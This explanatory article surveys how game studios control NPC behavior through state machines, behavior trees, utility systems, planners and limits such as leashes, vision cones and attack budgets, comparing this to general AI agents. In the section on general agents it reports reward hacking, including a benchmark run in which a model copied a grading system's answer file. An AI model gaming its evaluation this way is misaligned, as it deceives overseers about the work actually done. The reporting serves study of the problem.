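# What commercial game AI design practice reveals about controlling emergent agent behavior

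## What is game AI for, and when does its behavior count as emergent?

Game AI is the software that chooses the actions of game agents, the computer-controlled actors in a video game. Most game agents are non-player characters, or NPCs, which have a role in the game's world, such as a guard or a merchant. Others are bots, which play in place of a human as an opponent, teammate or tester. A studio writes a method for choosing an agent's moves instead of dictating each one. The method may be, for example, a behavior tree (a branching list of conditions and actions that the program checks in priority order) or a planner (a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal). The agent then runs in a world where players, physics and other agents keep changing the situation.

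Game AI often behaves in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. For decades, studios have encouraged some of these surprises and suppressed others. Their experience now interests people outside games because newer AI systems also act on their own, and do so on real files, accounts and machines. How much of that experience applies to these systems depends partly on what the studios were trying to achieve.

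### The player's experience

University AI courses are largely about agents that perceive their surroundings and act to maximize their chances of success. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, the opening chapter of an industry handbook, places game AI closer to film animation, with the sole purpose of helping developers create a compelling experience for the player. Wile E. Coyote rarely acts to maximize his chances of success, and the cartoons would be worse if he did. Dill avoids calling the goal "fun" because some designers want to frighten players or tell them a story.

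An enemy can do its job well and still lose. The original *Warcraft* (1994), a strategy game in which players build and defend a base, shows how far a studio might take this idea. The program waited a fixed time, then created enemy units just outside the player's range of vision until the player's defenses were nearly overwhelmed. It didn't have to construct buildings or save money. Both weak and strong players got a desperate battle that they narrowly won. Dill confirmed this account with Bob Fitch, who led the AI work on Blizzard's strategy games.

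The trick worked only while players did not know about it, and the internet has made them harder to fool. Subtler cheats can still work. In *Kohan 2*, another strategy game, the developers gave the computer opponent a random chance, about every 30 seconds, to explore a spot chosen because it held something worth finding. They also gave it the rough strength of enemy forces in an area, but not the position of each unit. According to Dill, no reviewer noticed either cheat, and many of the clever behaviors that reviewers praised were side effects of them.

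Wetzel and Anderson point out in *What You See Is Not What You Get* that an unbeatable opponent is a poor product to sell to players who want to have fun, although many developers assume that the best AI is the one that wins most. An opponent that is too easy to beat is not much better. In *Playing to Lose* (2008), Soren Johnson, who worked on the AI of the strategy series *Civilization*, distinguished "good" AI from "fun" AI and placed *Civilization* awkwardly between the two.

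In Dill's view, a studio must never let its characters show "artificial stupidity", meaning actions that look plainly wrong, such as walking into a wall or ignoring a player who is shooting. People often change their minds, but when an NPC does so, players tend to suspect a faulty algorithm. *Creatures* showed a "puzzled" icon over a creature that had changed its mind, so that players would take the change as deliberate. Because players judge an action by how it looks, even a sensible decision can fail if they can't see the reason for it.

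Designers want authorial control, meaning the ability to tune an agent until it delivers the experience they have in mind. They also want the agent to react to what is actually happening. Dill thinks a studio can have both, but a reactive agent is harder to tune. The developer can't change its actions directly, as with a scripted character, and instead changes how it weighs the situation. The developer then has to work out how that change will affect the agent's decisions in every other situation, and some of those decisions will be unexpected.

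### Behavior that nobody wrote

Emergent behavior is behavior that no designer wrote, produced by rules, agents and players interacting. Suppose a designer gives a castle two rules. Goats eat any plant they can reach, and guards arrest whoever damages the royal garden. A goat strays in and eats a rose, so the guard at the gate arrests it and takes it to jail, leaving the gate open. Both rules worked as written, but together they created a way into the castle that the designer didn't write.

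Real games produce very similar scenes. In *What Works And Why*, the designer Tom Francis describes one from the cave-exploring game *Spelunky*. Tribesmen, a type of enemy, automatically pick up boomerangs, and shopkeepers turn violent when anyone leaves with unpaid goods. Francis ran when he saw a tribesman who had lost his boomerang wander into a shop that had one for sale. The shopkeeper killed the tribesman, another shopkeeper, a dog and eventually himself, though Francis had done nothing to set it off.

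*Scripting Versus Emergence* (Sweetser and Wiles, 2005) explains why some games have many more of these events than others. Under a scripted approach, a programmer who wants a gun to break a window writes a direct link between that gun and that window. Under an emergent approach, the programmer gives bullets certain properties and glass a general response to them, so any gun breaks any window, including windows that another designer adds later. General rules save labor and make the world more consistent, but they also reduce the designer's control, because they apply in cases nobody listed and sometimes produce unwanted results. Testing helps only to a point, since Sweetser and Wiles warn that emergent events can be too numerous or too subtle for a development team to predict or detect.

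Theorists disagree about how much of this counts as emergent. Harvey Smith, the lead designer of *Deus Ex* (2000), gave the industry a popular example of emergence in *The Future of Game Design* (2001). A streetlamp comes on when its sensor detects darkness. The light attracts crickets, which pile up over the sensor and keep the lamp on all the time. Smith also described how players used the proximity mines in *Deus Ex*, which stuck to walls and were solid enough to stand on. Players fixed one mine to a wall, climbed onto it, fixed another higher up, and reached back for the first. By repeating this, they could climb any wall in the game and leave the area the designers had marked out.

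Juul (2002), in *The Open and the Closed*, objected that mine climbing is not emergence in any technical sense, because anyone can easily derive it from the rules. He called it "rule interaction" and reserved "emergence" for things like the teamwork needed to win at *Counter-Strike*, which no rule mentions. He also rejected the designer's surprise as a test, because a critic would have to find out what Smith and his colleagues had anticipated at the time. Soler-Adillon, in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, distinguishes two meanings of emergence: order that arises from many local interactions without anyone directing it, and the appearance of something new.

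For controlling behavior, the looser usage is more practical. A studio has to deal with players on top of its walls whether or not a theorist could have deduced the trick from the rules. Asking what the designers *wrote* also avoids most of Juul's difficulty, because the answer can be found in the code and design documents without relying on anybody's memory.

### Wanted, harmless and game-breaking emergence

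Some emergent behavior is the reason the game exists. Most designers would be delighted to see a player get into the castle by luring the goat into the garden with a cabbage. Smith judged that *Deus Ex* succeeded where its flexible systems interacted and failed where the team fell back on special cases. For example, the designers made one security alarm unavoidable because the plot required it, and players who had spent most of their time and resources on defeating security systems felt robbed. Removing every surprise also does harm, at least in a game that promises freedom.

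Other emergent behavior is harmless. If the castle jail slowly fills with goats, the studio can leave it alone, or build on the joke if it likes it. PC Gamer's *When bugs become features* reports that players of the space survival game *Deep Sixed* recorded the mating calls of prey animals and used them to distract predators. The studio worried that this would make the predators too easy to survive. In *Wildfire*, ice staircases began as an unplanned trick. The developer chose to support them as a proper set of actions, although he found that such systems add a great deal of development time.

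Emergent behavior can also break the game. If the arrested goat's guard also carries a key that the player needs, and he never comes back from the jail, the player cannot finish. More often the damage comes from an exploit, which is a way to gain an advantage or reward that the rules permit but the designers did not intend. Johnson's *GD Column 17* (Game Developer, 2011) describes a famous one. In early *Civilization* games, every city worked its home tile for free, on top of one tile per citizen, so a hundred citizens worked 150 tiles if they were spread over fifty small cities but only 105 if they lived in five large ones. Players who noticed this covered the map with tiny settlements. This made the highest difficulty levels trivially easy and each game very tedious to manage, yet many players could not stop doing it. For *Civilization 4*, the team added a maintenance cost per city that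 rose with the number of cities, so that expanding too early crippled a player's economy.

The *Civilization* developers used the phrase "water finds a crack" to describe how players treat a game as an optimization puzzle and find it very hard to ignore a hole once they know about it. Deciding which holes to close takes judgment. In most games that can be saved, a player who loses a battle can reload and fight it again until the result is better. In *Civilization 3*, the team removed this temptation by storing the game's random seed in the save file, so that the same battle always came out the same way. Some players were grateful, but others missed being able to reload for a better result, and a few thought the game was now cheating them. The team eventually made the feature optional.

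The maintenance cost changed which actions were worthwhile. A studio can also restrict an agent directly, for instance by forbidding guards to leave the gate while on duty or by making goats exempt from arrest. A guardrail is any limit that keeps an agent's behavior within what the designer accepts. Sweetser and Wiles recommend that developers fix the boundaries, such as the story and the objectives, and let behavior emerge freely inside them. It is hard to know where the boundaries need to go. Smith's team would have closed the gap that the mine climbers found if anyone had thought of it.

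### From game agents to general agents

Software can also optimize, as people did in *Civilization*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. When Dill was writing, very few games used machine learning for their core AI, partly because designers describe what they want in ordinary words, and nobody knows how to write a formula for "excitement". A developer who trains an agent has to reward something measurable instead. The agent may then engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward was meant to express.

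Telling a hack from a good idea can be as hard as telling an exploit from clever play. DeepMind (2020) placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum. It put move 37, the strange and brilliant move its program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, at the desirable end. It put an agent that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another, but got its reward by flipping the block over, at the other end. DeepMind said it had no objective way to draw the line between the two kinds of solution.

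Reward hacking also occurs in general agents. A general agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out open-ended tasks with real tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such systems pursue goals with little or no human oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), agents differ from earlier generative models in that they take actions that directly change their surroundings and any system they are linked to.

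*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computing tasks that contained tempting shortcuts. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes roughly eight steps if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of ready-made answers that belonged to the grading system and copied them in two steps. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman uses "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement itself, and "specification gaming" for the broader behavior of meeting the letter of an objective but missing its point. In a game the two often coincide, because the score is both the objective and the measurement.

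Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers and users may not intend the same thing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the term can also refer to the values of particular communities or of society as a whole. A game designer has a narrower version of the problem. A guard character, for example, has to behave as the designer intended, even though players are actively looking for places where its programmed behavior differs from that intent.

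This is the main reason to compare the two fields. Studios have long released semi-autonomous agents to the public, sometimes to millions of people, many of whom try to break them and share their methods. As Johnson admitted in Game Developer, designers often do not understand their own games until that happens. The industry has had to develop practices for finding problems earlier and fixing the ones it missed.

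There is also good reason to doubt that lessons from game AI apply to general agents. Rabin's *The Illusion of Intelligence* describes the intelligence that studios manage to program as "fairly constrained and painfully brittle". Many NPCs stay within bounds partly because they can't do much else. They also live in closed worlds. If a studio decides that goats can walk, eat and go to jail, those abilities may combine in odd ways, but the goats will never acquire new ones. A general agent with a command line can write itself a new tool in the middle of a task, and it connects to systems whose builders mostly did not anticipate it.

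## How do studios control what a character can decide?

A studio controls a character most directly through the code that picks its next action. Commercial games commonly use four methods, which differ in how much of the choice the designer makes beforehand and how much the program works out while the game runs. From least to most freedom for the character, they are finite state machines, behavior trees, utility systems and planners. The example for all four is the guard at the castle gate, who can patrol, investigate a noise, attack an intruder or flee.

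### Finite state machines

A finite state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and the character is always in exactly one state. The guard has four states: Patrol, Investigate, Attack and Flee. The designer writes every permitted transition by hand. The guard moves from Patrol to Investigate when he hears a noise, from Investigate to Attack when he sees an intruder, and from Attack to Flee when he is badly wounded. Once he recovers, he returns to Patrol.

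A character cannot make a transition that the designer left out. Under these rules, the guard never goes straight from Patrol to Attack, and anyone can see that from the diagram. But this also means that the guard doesn't react to an intruder who walks up silently in plain view. Testers have to find missing transitions like this one, and the number they might have to check grows quickly, from 12 with four states to 90 with ten.

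Buitron Lopez (2026), in *A Memory-Driven Action Selection Framework for Scalable Ambient NPC Behavior*, writes that state machines are easy to debug and take very little computation to run. However, they limit variety, so a player who watches such a character for long enough will see the same patterns repeat.

Larger state machines also become hard to change. In Monolith's spy game *No One Lives Forever 2*, each goal contained its own state machine. Jeff Orkin, who worked at the studio, recalls in *Three States and a Plan* (2006) that the game had unfit policemen who stopped to catch their breath during a chase. Only the policemen did this, but the team had to add a branch to the Chase machine that other characters also used. Late in development, the team decided that characters should switch on the light when they entered a dark room, and the programmers had to change the state machine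 in every goal.

Ubisoft had the same problem with *Assassin's Creed*. *Postmortem* (Girard, 2021) describes how, by the end of work on *Assassin's Creed Syndicate* (2015), new behaviors often had side effects on other states, and the staff were spending more and more of their time on edge cases. A state machine of that size still defines everything the character can do, but no one on the team can keep track of all of it.

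### Behavior trees

In a behavior tree, the designer ranks the behaviors and does not write the transitions. The guard's tree could be a single list:

1. Flee, if his health is below 25%.
2. Attack, if he can see an enemy.
3. Investigate, if he has heard a noise in the last ten seconds.
4. Patrol.

The program goes through the list in regular updates, or "ticks", usually many times a second. Each time it starts at the top and runs the first behavior whose condition holds. A behavior then reports success, failure or "running", to use the terms given by Robohub, a robotics site (robot builders have taken up the method too). Here are five moments from one bad night:

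| Moment | Health | What has happened | Result of the checks | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nothing | Flee, attack and investigate fail | Patrols |
| 2 | 100% | A crate falls behind the stable | Flee and attack fail, investigate passes | Walks to the stable |
| 3 | 100% | He sees a thief | Flee fails, attack passes | Attacks |
| 4 | 20% | The thief stabs him | Flee passes | Runs |
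| 5 | 20% | The thief is out of sight | Flee passes | Keeps running |

This guarantees that a behavior never runs while one above it qualifies, so a guard with less than 25% health will never attack. The tree also checks for visible enemies on every update, which solves the problem of the silent intruder.

Playing the scene still reveals faults that are easy to miss in the list. Nothing restores the guard's health, so after the fifth moment he runs forever. If the thief had ducked behind a cart mid-fight, and the crate had fallen more than ten seconds earlier, the guard would have calmly returned to his patrol, so the designer needs to add a search behavior. If the guard did heal slowly, his health might hover around 25% and he would keep switching between running and fighting.

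Damian Isla, the AI programmer on the shooter *Halo 2* (2004), called this flipping "dithering" and wanted to avoid it at all costs. The game's core tree held about 50 behaviors, and the AI had to run at least 30 times a second (Isla, 2005, *GDC 2005 Proceeding*). Isla considered scoring each behavior by relevance and running the one with the highest score. In his experience, adjusting such scores to get a specific set of priorities is feasible with two or three behaviors and almost impossible with twenty. *Halo 2* therefore used yes-or-no conditions, most often in a ranked list like the guard's.

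A fixed ranking makes exceptions awkward. A soldier on the player's side should normally fight rather than climb into a nearby vehicle, but he should climb in if the player is driving it. Isla's answer was the "impulse", a small trigger high in the list that points to a behavior lower down. The team put a "player is in a vehicle" impulse above fighting and left the ordinary "enter vehicle" behavior below it, so the list shows both the rule and its exception.

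Sudden events also went through the tree, so they could not bypass its priority order. When a squad's leader died, the code added a "flee because the leader died" impulse to each survivor's tree for a second or two, rather than forcing the survivors to flee. Higher-ranked behaviors could still override the impulse, so a soldier who was getting into the player's vehicle would continue.

Level designers could also assign a "style", which is a list of allowed and forbidden behaviors. Defensive styles ruled out charging and searching, and aggressive ones ruled out self-preservation. Isla considered styles very powerful and very dangerous. A forbidden behavior could not run, but a carelessly designed style could leave a character with nothing to do, or with so few behaviors that its actions looked random. Designers therefore usually picked from a small library that the lead designer and the AI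 programmer had both approved.

Even with yes-or-no conditions, the team had many numbers to maintain. Isla calculated that three parameters per behavior, with about 115 behaviors and 30 character types, came to 10,350 values. The team reduced this by letting each type inherit its settings from a parent. For example, a white elite is an alien soldier that is tougher and fights harder than the red version, so its file needed to list only those differences.

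A basic tree always responds the same way to the same conditions. *Halo 2* could make some choices at random, but Isla did not treat predictability as a defect. He wanted players to be able to explain what they saw, for example that a grunt ran away because they drew an energy sword, then turned and fought because they had cornered it.

### Utility systems

The tree above treats a guard with 26% health the same as a guard with 100% health. Utility systems account for such differences by scoring every available action and picking the one with the highest score, or one of the highest. In *Dual-Utility Reasoning*, Dill contrasts this with the yes-or-no questions used in state machines and behavior trees, and considers utility systems better at handling the nuances of a situation.

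Suppose the designer gives the guard these formulas:

- Flee scores *caution* × *health lost* × *danger*. Health lost runs from 0 to 1. Danger is 1 if he sees an enemy, 0.5 if he has only heard a noise, and 0 otherwise.
- Attack scores 60 if he sees an enemy, and 0 otherwise.
- Investigate scores 40 if he has heard a noise, and 0 otherwise.
- Patrol always scores 10.

The designer can adjust the *caution* parameter, which starts at 90. The guard now hears a noise, sees the thief and has 40% of his health left, so his health lost is 0.6.

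| Action | Score with caution 90 | Score with caution 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Flee | 90 × 0.6 × 1 = 54 | 110 × 0.6 × 1 = 66 |
| Attack | 60 | 60 |
| Investigate | 40 | 40 |
| Patrol | 10 | 10 |

The guard attacks when his caution is 90 but flees when it is 110. The designer can also calculate the exact health level at which he switches. He flees when *caution* × *health lost* is more than 60, so raising caution from 90 to 110 moves the switch from 33% health to about 45%.

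The change may have done more than the designer intended. Suppose a guard with 20% health hears a crate fall but sees nobody. Before the change, Flee scored 90 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36, and he went to investigate. Now it scores 44, and he runs away. The designer's adjustment to fights has also changed what the guard does when there is no fight. With four actions, someone might catch this on paper. Twenty actions make 190 pairs whose ranking can change, each depending on several inputs, and only playing the game will show which of these changes matter.

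Games usually have no natural unit that would give a correct value for caution, so designers tend to use flexible formulas with many parameters and tune them by hand. *Utility systems* gives evolutionary biology as an example of a field that does have a natural unit: the value of hunting an animal can be the calories gained from eating it minus the calories burned in the hunt.

Some additions make the scores easier to manage. Buitron Lopez describes "inertia", a temporary bonus for whatever the character is already doing. If the guard's current action gets 10 extra points and caution is back at 90, an attacking guard fights until his health drops below 22%, and a fleeing guard keeps running until his health rises above 44%. Between those values he continues what he was doing, which stops the dithering. Designers can also sort actions into priority groups, so that the program considers a lower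 group only if nothing in a higher one applies. This restores some of the behavior tree's guarantee. Multiplying by zero sets another hard limit. When there is no danger, Flee scores 0, and no value of caution can make the guard run.

The tuning gives the studio variety, because two guards with slightly different caution values will behave differently in the same fight. The program can also choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. But then a guard with 5% health, whose scores are 85.5 for Flee and 60 for Attack, will attack about four times in ten if those are his only options. A designer who wants him to flee every time has to remove the randomness in that situation.

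### Planners

All the methods so far select one behavior at a time, while a planner builds a sequence of actions. Orkin's team built a planner for the shooter *F.E.A.R.* (2005) and called the method goal-oriented action planning, or GOAP. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it can start), effects (what will be true afterwards) and a cost.

The thief has now locked himself in the castle storehouse. The guard's goal is to have him in custody, and the designer has provided three actions:

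| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | None | Guard has the key | 6 |
| Unlock door | Guard has the key | The way is open | 1 |
| Arrest thief | The way is open | Thief is in custody | 2 |

The search can work backward from the goal. Only Arrest puts the thief in custody, and it requires an open way. Unlock opens the way but requires the key, which Fetch provides. Nobody scripted the resulting plan, although anybody could have predicted it: fetch the key, unlock the door and arrest the thief, at a total cost of 9.

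Some weeks later, players discover that they can keep the guards out by piling furniture in a gateway. The designer adds a fourth action, Burn Obstacle. It requires a wooden obstacle and a torch, which guards carry at night. It opens the way and adds 3 to a plan's total. The barricades no longer work, but the storehouse door is also a wooden obstacle, and a plan to burn it and then arrest the thief totals 5 rather than 9. So the next time a thief hides in the storehouse, the guard sets fire to the building, which holds the castle's winter supplies.

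Raising the cost of burning to 8 brings the burning plan's total to 10, so the guard goes for the key again. But if a player steals the key, burning the door is the only plan left, and the guard will do it however high the cost, because costs only rank the available plans. To ensure that guards never burn buildings, the designer has to rule it out in the action's precondition or remove the action.

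A planner's strongest guarantee is that a character can't take an action it hasn't been given. Orkin demonstrated this by giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walked his rounds and fired his gun. The assassin jumped up and clung to a wall, then dropped down to attack with his fists. The rat had no attack action, so the search found no plan for killing the enemy and the rat kept patrolling. Designers can decide with certainty which actions a character is able to take, but the order in which it will take them is much harder to review. Ten actions can form 5,040 sequences of four different actions, and an eleventh adds another 2,880. Most will fail on their preconditions, but nobody will review all the rest.

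Monolith accepted this because it had one AI programmer and a lot of characters. Orkin said that existing techniques could have produced any single behavior in *F.E.A.R.*, but that the combinations had become unmanageable. With a planner, the team could add goals and actions without writing the transitions between them. Late in development, they made a new flying drone enemy by combining a ghost's actions for moving through the air with a soldier's for shooting.

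The planner also made the soldiers resourceful. If a player held a door shut, a soldier would try to open it and fail. The program would record that the door was blocked and search again, and the soldier would kick the door. If that failed too, he would dive through a window. The same mechanism led the guard to burn down the storehouse. When one route was closed, the search found another among the permitted actions. Monolith wanted the game to feel like an action film, so it welcomed the soldier's dive through the window.

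Players also saw the soldiers flank them, though the game had no flanking behavior. A separate squad program would order a soldier to move to safe cover, and if a wall was in the way, he went around it and came out beside the player. Orkin wrote that the game "did not have any complex squad behaviors at all". The behaviors players saw came from squad orders, individual decisions and the shape of the level.

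These characters make short, simple plans. According to *Planning for millions of NPCs in Real-Time*, plans in first-person shooters run in a strict order and contain only one action of each type, such as one reload or one dodge. When a plan this short surprises someone, it is usually easy to understand afterwards. Short plans can still be bad, as the makers of *Oblivion* learned when they gave a whole population its own goals.

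Ubisoft Quebec switched from state machines to GOAP for *Assassin's Creed Odyssey* (2018), knowing that its designers would lose the total control they were used to. Designers would write the rules, and characters would work out how to act within them. In Girard's account, the team started from the "misguided assumption" that a character should always choose the best available behavior. Their first test was a guard who chose whatever made the most sense to burn. The test worked well, but always picking the optimal action suits a chess opponent better than the game's characters, who were there to tell a story.

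When testing its planner, the *Odyssey* team spent more time on why something didn't happen than on why something did. An absent action leaves nothing to look at, so the programmers logged every step the planner tried. For their next game, *Immortals Fenyx Rising*, they also logged why the planner had not considered an action. Crystal Dynamics, the studio behind *Tomb Raider*, had a similar need. *Goal-Oriented Action Planning*, a 2015 conference talk on GDC Vault, covered how the studio debugged GOAP behaviors that were "often novel or unexpected".

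A planner varies a character's behavior only when the situation around the character changes. Otherwise it chooses the same plan each time. Searching for a plan also takes processor time. To save some, *Odyssey* offered the planner only the closest object for each action, and characters sometimes doubled back because the closest torch or shovel lay in the wrong direction. *Immortals* let the planner compare up to three objects.

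### Planning from written recipes

Hierarchical task networks, or HTNs, are planners that give up some of this freedom, because the designer specifies both the actions and the permitted ways of combining them. Troy Humphreys describes the method in a chapter of the first volume of Game AI Pro, a series of handbooks by working developers. A *primitive* task is a single step that a character can perform, such as uprooting a tree to use as a club. A *compound* task must be broken into smaller ones, and the designer supplies one or more methods for doing so.

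For the guard, "catch the thief in the storehouse" is a compound task with two methods:

- If he has the key, unlock the door and arrest the thief.
- If the key is in the barracks, fetch it, unlock the door and arrest the thief.

The planner takes the first method whose conditions hold and breaks down any compound tasks inside it until only primitive ones remain. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries another method. Adding Burn Obstacle to the guard's abilities doesn't change what the guard does at the storehouse, because burning can appear in a plan only after somebody writes it into a method. The lecture slides *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018) state that the planner "will not try arbitrary actions".

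The drawback, according to the same slides, is that the designer needs a useful recipe for every task. If a player steals the key, neither of the guard's methods applies and he has no plan. The GOAP guard would still have done something, though perhaps not what a guard should do. A designer who thinks of the stolen key can add a third method, such as posting a second guard at the door and waiting.

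HTNs also need testing. A task with three compound parts, each with four methods, can produce up to 64 plans, and the designer who approved every piece has probably not looked at every combination. Still, each combination follows an outline that somebody wrote and a reviewer can read. HTNs therefore seem to me the better choice for a studio that wants its characters to show some initiative without burning down storehouses.

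### What studios use now

Studios still use the older methods daily. The March 2026 program of the Game Developers Conference (GDC), the industry's main gathering for programmers and designers, included a session on game AI without machine learning. That session, *Game AI Roundtable Day 1* (GDC, 2026), listed behavior trees and utility systems among the established techniques. Guerrilla, the studio behind the *Horizon* games, uses HTNs. *HTN Planning in Decima* (Verweij, 2024) explains how an HTN planner drives the high-level decisions of characters in the studio's engine.

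Buitron Lopez found that commercial games rarely rely on just one method of controlling characters. Unreal Engine, the most widely used engine in a 2026 survey of developers, includes a tool that merges state machines with behavior trees. GDC's *Game Artificial Intelligence (AI) Summit* lists a 2025 talk by Warhorse Studios on combining GOAP with behavior trees for the role-playing game *Kingdom Come: Deliverance II*. The game has nearly 2,400 NPCs with daily routines, according to GDC Vault's *Supporting Thousands of NPCs in 'Kingdom Come'*.

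Combining methods lets a studio choose where to allow freedom. *F.E.A.R.* kept a state machine with only three states underneath its planner. Two of the states were effectively the same, so characters carried out every plan by moving somewhere or playing an animation. Ubisoft's *Odyssey* instead limited which actions the planner could use. It sorted them into buckets for investigating, searching and fighting, and gave the planner only the bucket that matched the character's current state. Ubisoft did this to save processor time, and Girard admits that it limited the planner's strength. It also prevented a guard who was searching from making a plan that used a combat action.

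Processor time often limits what a character can decide before any design choice does. Buitron Lopez estimates that games spend roughly 5% to 10% of the time available for each frame on AI, and considers GOAP generally too demanding for large crowds. In *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which could show up to 10,000 people in a crowd, at most 40 had the full AI at once. The rest ran simpler AI, which left them fewer ways to behave unexpectedly.

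In a 2025 talk, "One Trillion Parameters and No Plans", Orkin presented language models as co-authors of HTNs, according to Atelico's *Musings from the AI and Games Conference 2025* (2025). The model drafts plans and behaviors and developers refine them, so people can still read them before a character follows them.

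## What limits do studios place around a character?

Any of these methods can lead a character to a bad decision, as the planner did when the guard burned down the storehouse, so studios also put limits outside the decision code, such as in the map or the damage rules. These limits apply whatever the character decides, so the designer doesn't have to foresee the decision.

### Where a character can go

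According to Film Stories' *Game AI*, characters in most games find their way with a navigation mesh, an invisible map of the surfaces they can walk on. If the castle's designer leaves the storehouse roof out of the mesh, no guard will plan a route over it, even to reach a thief sitting there.

The mesh can't show everything in a character's way, because players and physics move objects around. This happens in Valve's *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a cooperative shooter in which four survivors fight crowds of zombies. Booth explains in *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* that the program regularly checks the space just ahead of each zombie. If something blocks the path, it measures the free height above the zombie, looks for the lowest ledge with enough room, and plays whichever of several dozen climbing animations fits best. The climbing code handles obstacles along the route, which still comes from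 the mesh.

A mesh restricts the routes a character plans, but an explosion could still throw the guard onto the roof, where he would have no way down. Studios can handle such cases with a leash, a rule that pulls a character back when it gets too far from a set point. If the guard has a 30-meter leash measured from the gate and chases a thief farther than that, the program cancels the chase and sends him back. Without the leash, a thief could lure the guards into the woods one at a time and then walk into the castle.

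Players can also exploit leashes. An archer who stands 40 meters from the gate can shoot the guard, watch him charge and turn back, and shoot him again. The designer then needs another rule, such as making the guard take cover from attackers he can't reach.

The limit on how far a companion can stray has to move with the player. In *Left 4 Dead*, bots fill in for missing human survivors, and part of each bot's code is meant to keep it near the team. If a bot still gets far out of place "for any reason", the game teleports it back when no human is looking. Because the rule doesn't depend on the cause, it also covers faults that Valve never found.

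The monster in *Alien: Isolation* (2014), a horror game by Creative Assembly, also has a leash. The player hides from a single alien on a space station, and many players suspected that the alien was tied to them. *Should the Monster Play Fair?*, Švelch's study of players' forum discussions, reports that modders (players who alter a game's files) confirmed this by finding variables that set how far the alien would wander from the player. The game's most popular mod increased this distance. Some players thought the alien then behaved more naturally, but the mod also seemed to break other parts of the game, and one user called the result "too unpredictable".

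### What a character can notice

A game engine has the exact position of every player at all times. Film Stories describes much of an AI designer's work as limiting how much of this information a character can use. For example, if a guard's behavior tree makes him attack when he can see an enemy, someone has to define what counts as seeing.

Studios usually limit what a character can see with a vision cone. The program checks whether the player is close enough to a guard and within a certain angle of the guard's gaze, then whether a wall blocks the line between them. It passes the enemy to the behavior tree only if all the checks succeed. In *Left 4 Dead*, each character has a separate vision component that runs these checks and keeps a list of what the character has recognized. Valve also gave the survivor bots simulated aim and reaction times, because players needed to believe that a bot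 replacing a human was fair.

Vision cones work poorly at close range, where they are very narrow. *The NPC AI of The Last of Us* (Panwar, 2022) reports that with the first version of the cone in Naughty Dog's 2013 game, enemies failed to notice a player standing right next to them. The developers replaced it with a shape whose angle is inversely proportional to distance.

Suppose the guard's angle of view, in degrees, is 240 divided by the distance in meters:

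| Distance | Angle of view | Width of the arc he sees | Width with an ordinary 60° cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 240° | 4.2 m | 1.0 m |
| 4 m | 60° | 4.2 m | 4.2 m |
| 12 m | 20° | 4.2 m | 12.6 m |

Under this rule, the arc has the same width at every distance. The guard notices a thief right beside him, but a thief can still slip past on the far side of the courtyard.

The alien in *Alien: Isolation* has four overlapping vision cones, for normal, focused, peripheral and close sight. According to Game Developer's *The Perfect Organism*, which draws on a talk by the game's lead AI programmer, Andy Bray, it can also sense footsteps, gunshots and the player's motion tracker. It can see a short distance behind itself, so players can't stay safe by following close behind. The designers could mark places where the alien never looks, so that it wouldn't catch players unfairly.

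A sensory limit works only if no other code bypasses it. If a programmer adds a behavior that reads the player's position directly from the engine, a guard can locate a player outside his vision cone, and tests of the cone will still pass. The developers of *Kohan 2* deliberately let the AI use some hidden information.

### What harm is possible

Some limits change the results of a character's actions but not the actions themselves. For instance, a designer can flag a character as unkillable, so that the damage code keeps the character alive when its health reaches zero. The flag prevents only death. A guard who carries a key the player needs seems an obvious candidate for it, but he could still go to the jail and never come back.

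*Alien: Isolation* protects its alien by restricting the player, who can distract it, and later hurt it and scare it off, but can't kill it. The game depends on this one enemy for a campaign of 12 to 18 hours. Game Developer calls the player's inability to kill the alien the biggest departure from earlier *Alien* games, which focused on giving the player power.

The survivor bots in *Left 4 Dead* can't hurt teammates with friendly fire and never use Molotovs (firebombs), which limits the harm they can do to their own side. A bot can still shoot a teammate by mistake, but the shot does no damage, whereas the Molotov rule removes the action altogether. Booth presents both rules as cheats that guarantee certain undesirable events cannot happen. He lists them under trust, since human players have to rely on their teammates' choices.

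### How many enemies can attack at once

If ten guards surround a thief, each guard's decision to attack is reasonable, but together they kill the thief before the player can react. Changing one guard's priorities will not reliably prevent this, because the problem comes from the guards' combined attacks.

*Kingdoms of Amalur: Reckoning* (2012), a role-playing game, limited the creatures and attacks that each target could face at once. "Beyond the Kung-Fu Circle", Michael Dawe's chapter in the first volume of Game AI Pro, explains the method. Creatures take positions in a ring around the player. Each creature has a grid weight, and the total weight of the creatures in the ring must stay below the player's grid capacity. Each attack also has a weight, and the total weight of the attacks under way must stay below a separate attack capacity. A central program called the stage manager grants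 or refuses each creature permission to approach and to attack, as Packt's *Building a fighting circle* describes in a recipe based on the game.

In an invented example of the budget, a guard weighs 3, a hound 1 and a troll 8, and the player's grid capacity is 10. Three guards can close in, for a total of 9, but a fourth would raise the total to 12, so it has to wait outside the ring. If the troll comes instead, there is room for a hound beside it but not a guard.

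Suppose three guards are in the ring and the attack capacity is also 10. A sword swing weighs 4 and a shove weighs 1.

| Request | Total if granted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A wants to swing | 4 | Yes |
| Guard B wants to swing | 8 | Yes |
| Guard C wants to swing | 12 | No |
| Guard C wants to shove | 9 | Yes |
| Guard C wants to swing, after his shove and A's swing have ended | 8 | Yes |

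Guard C would get the same answer whether it decided to swing using a state machine, a utility system or a planner. The designer can also make fights harder without changing the guards, by raising the attack capacity to 13 so that all three can swing at once.

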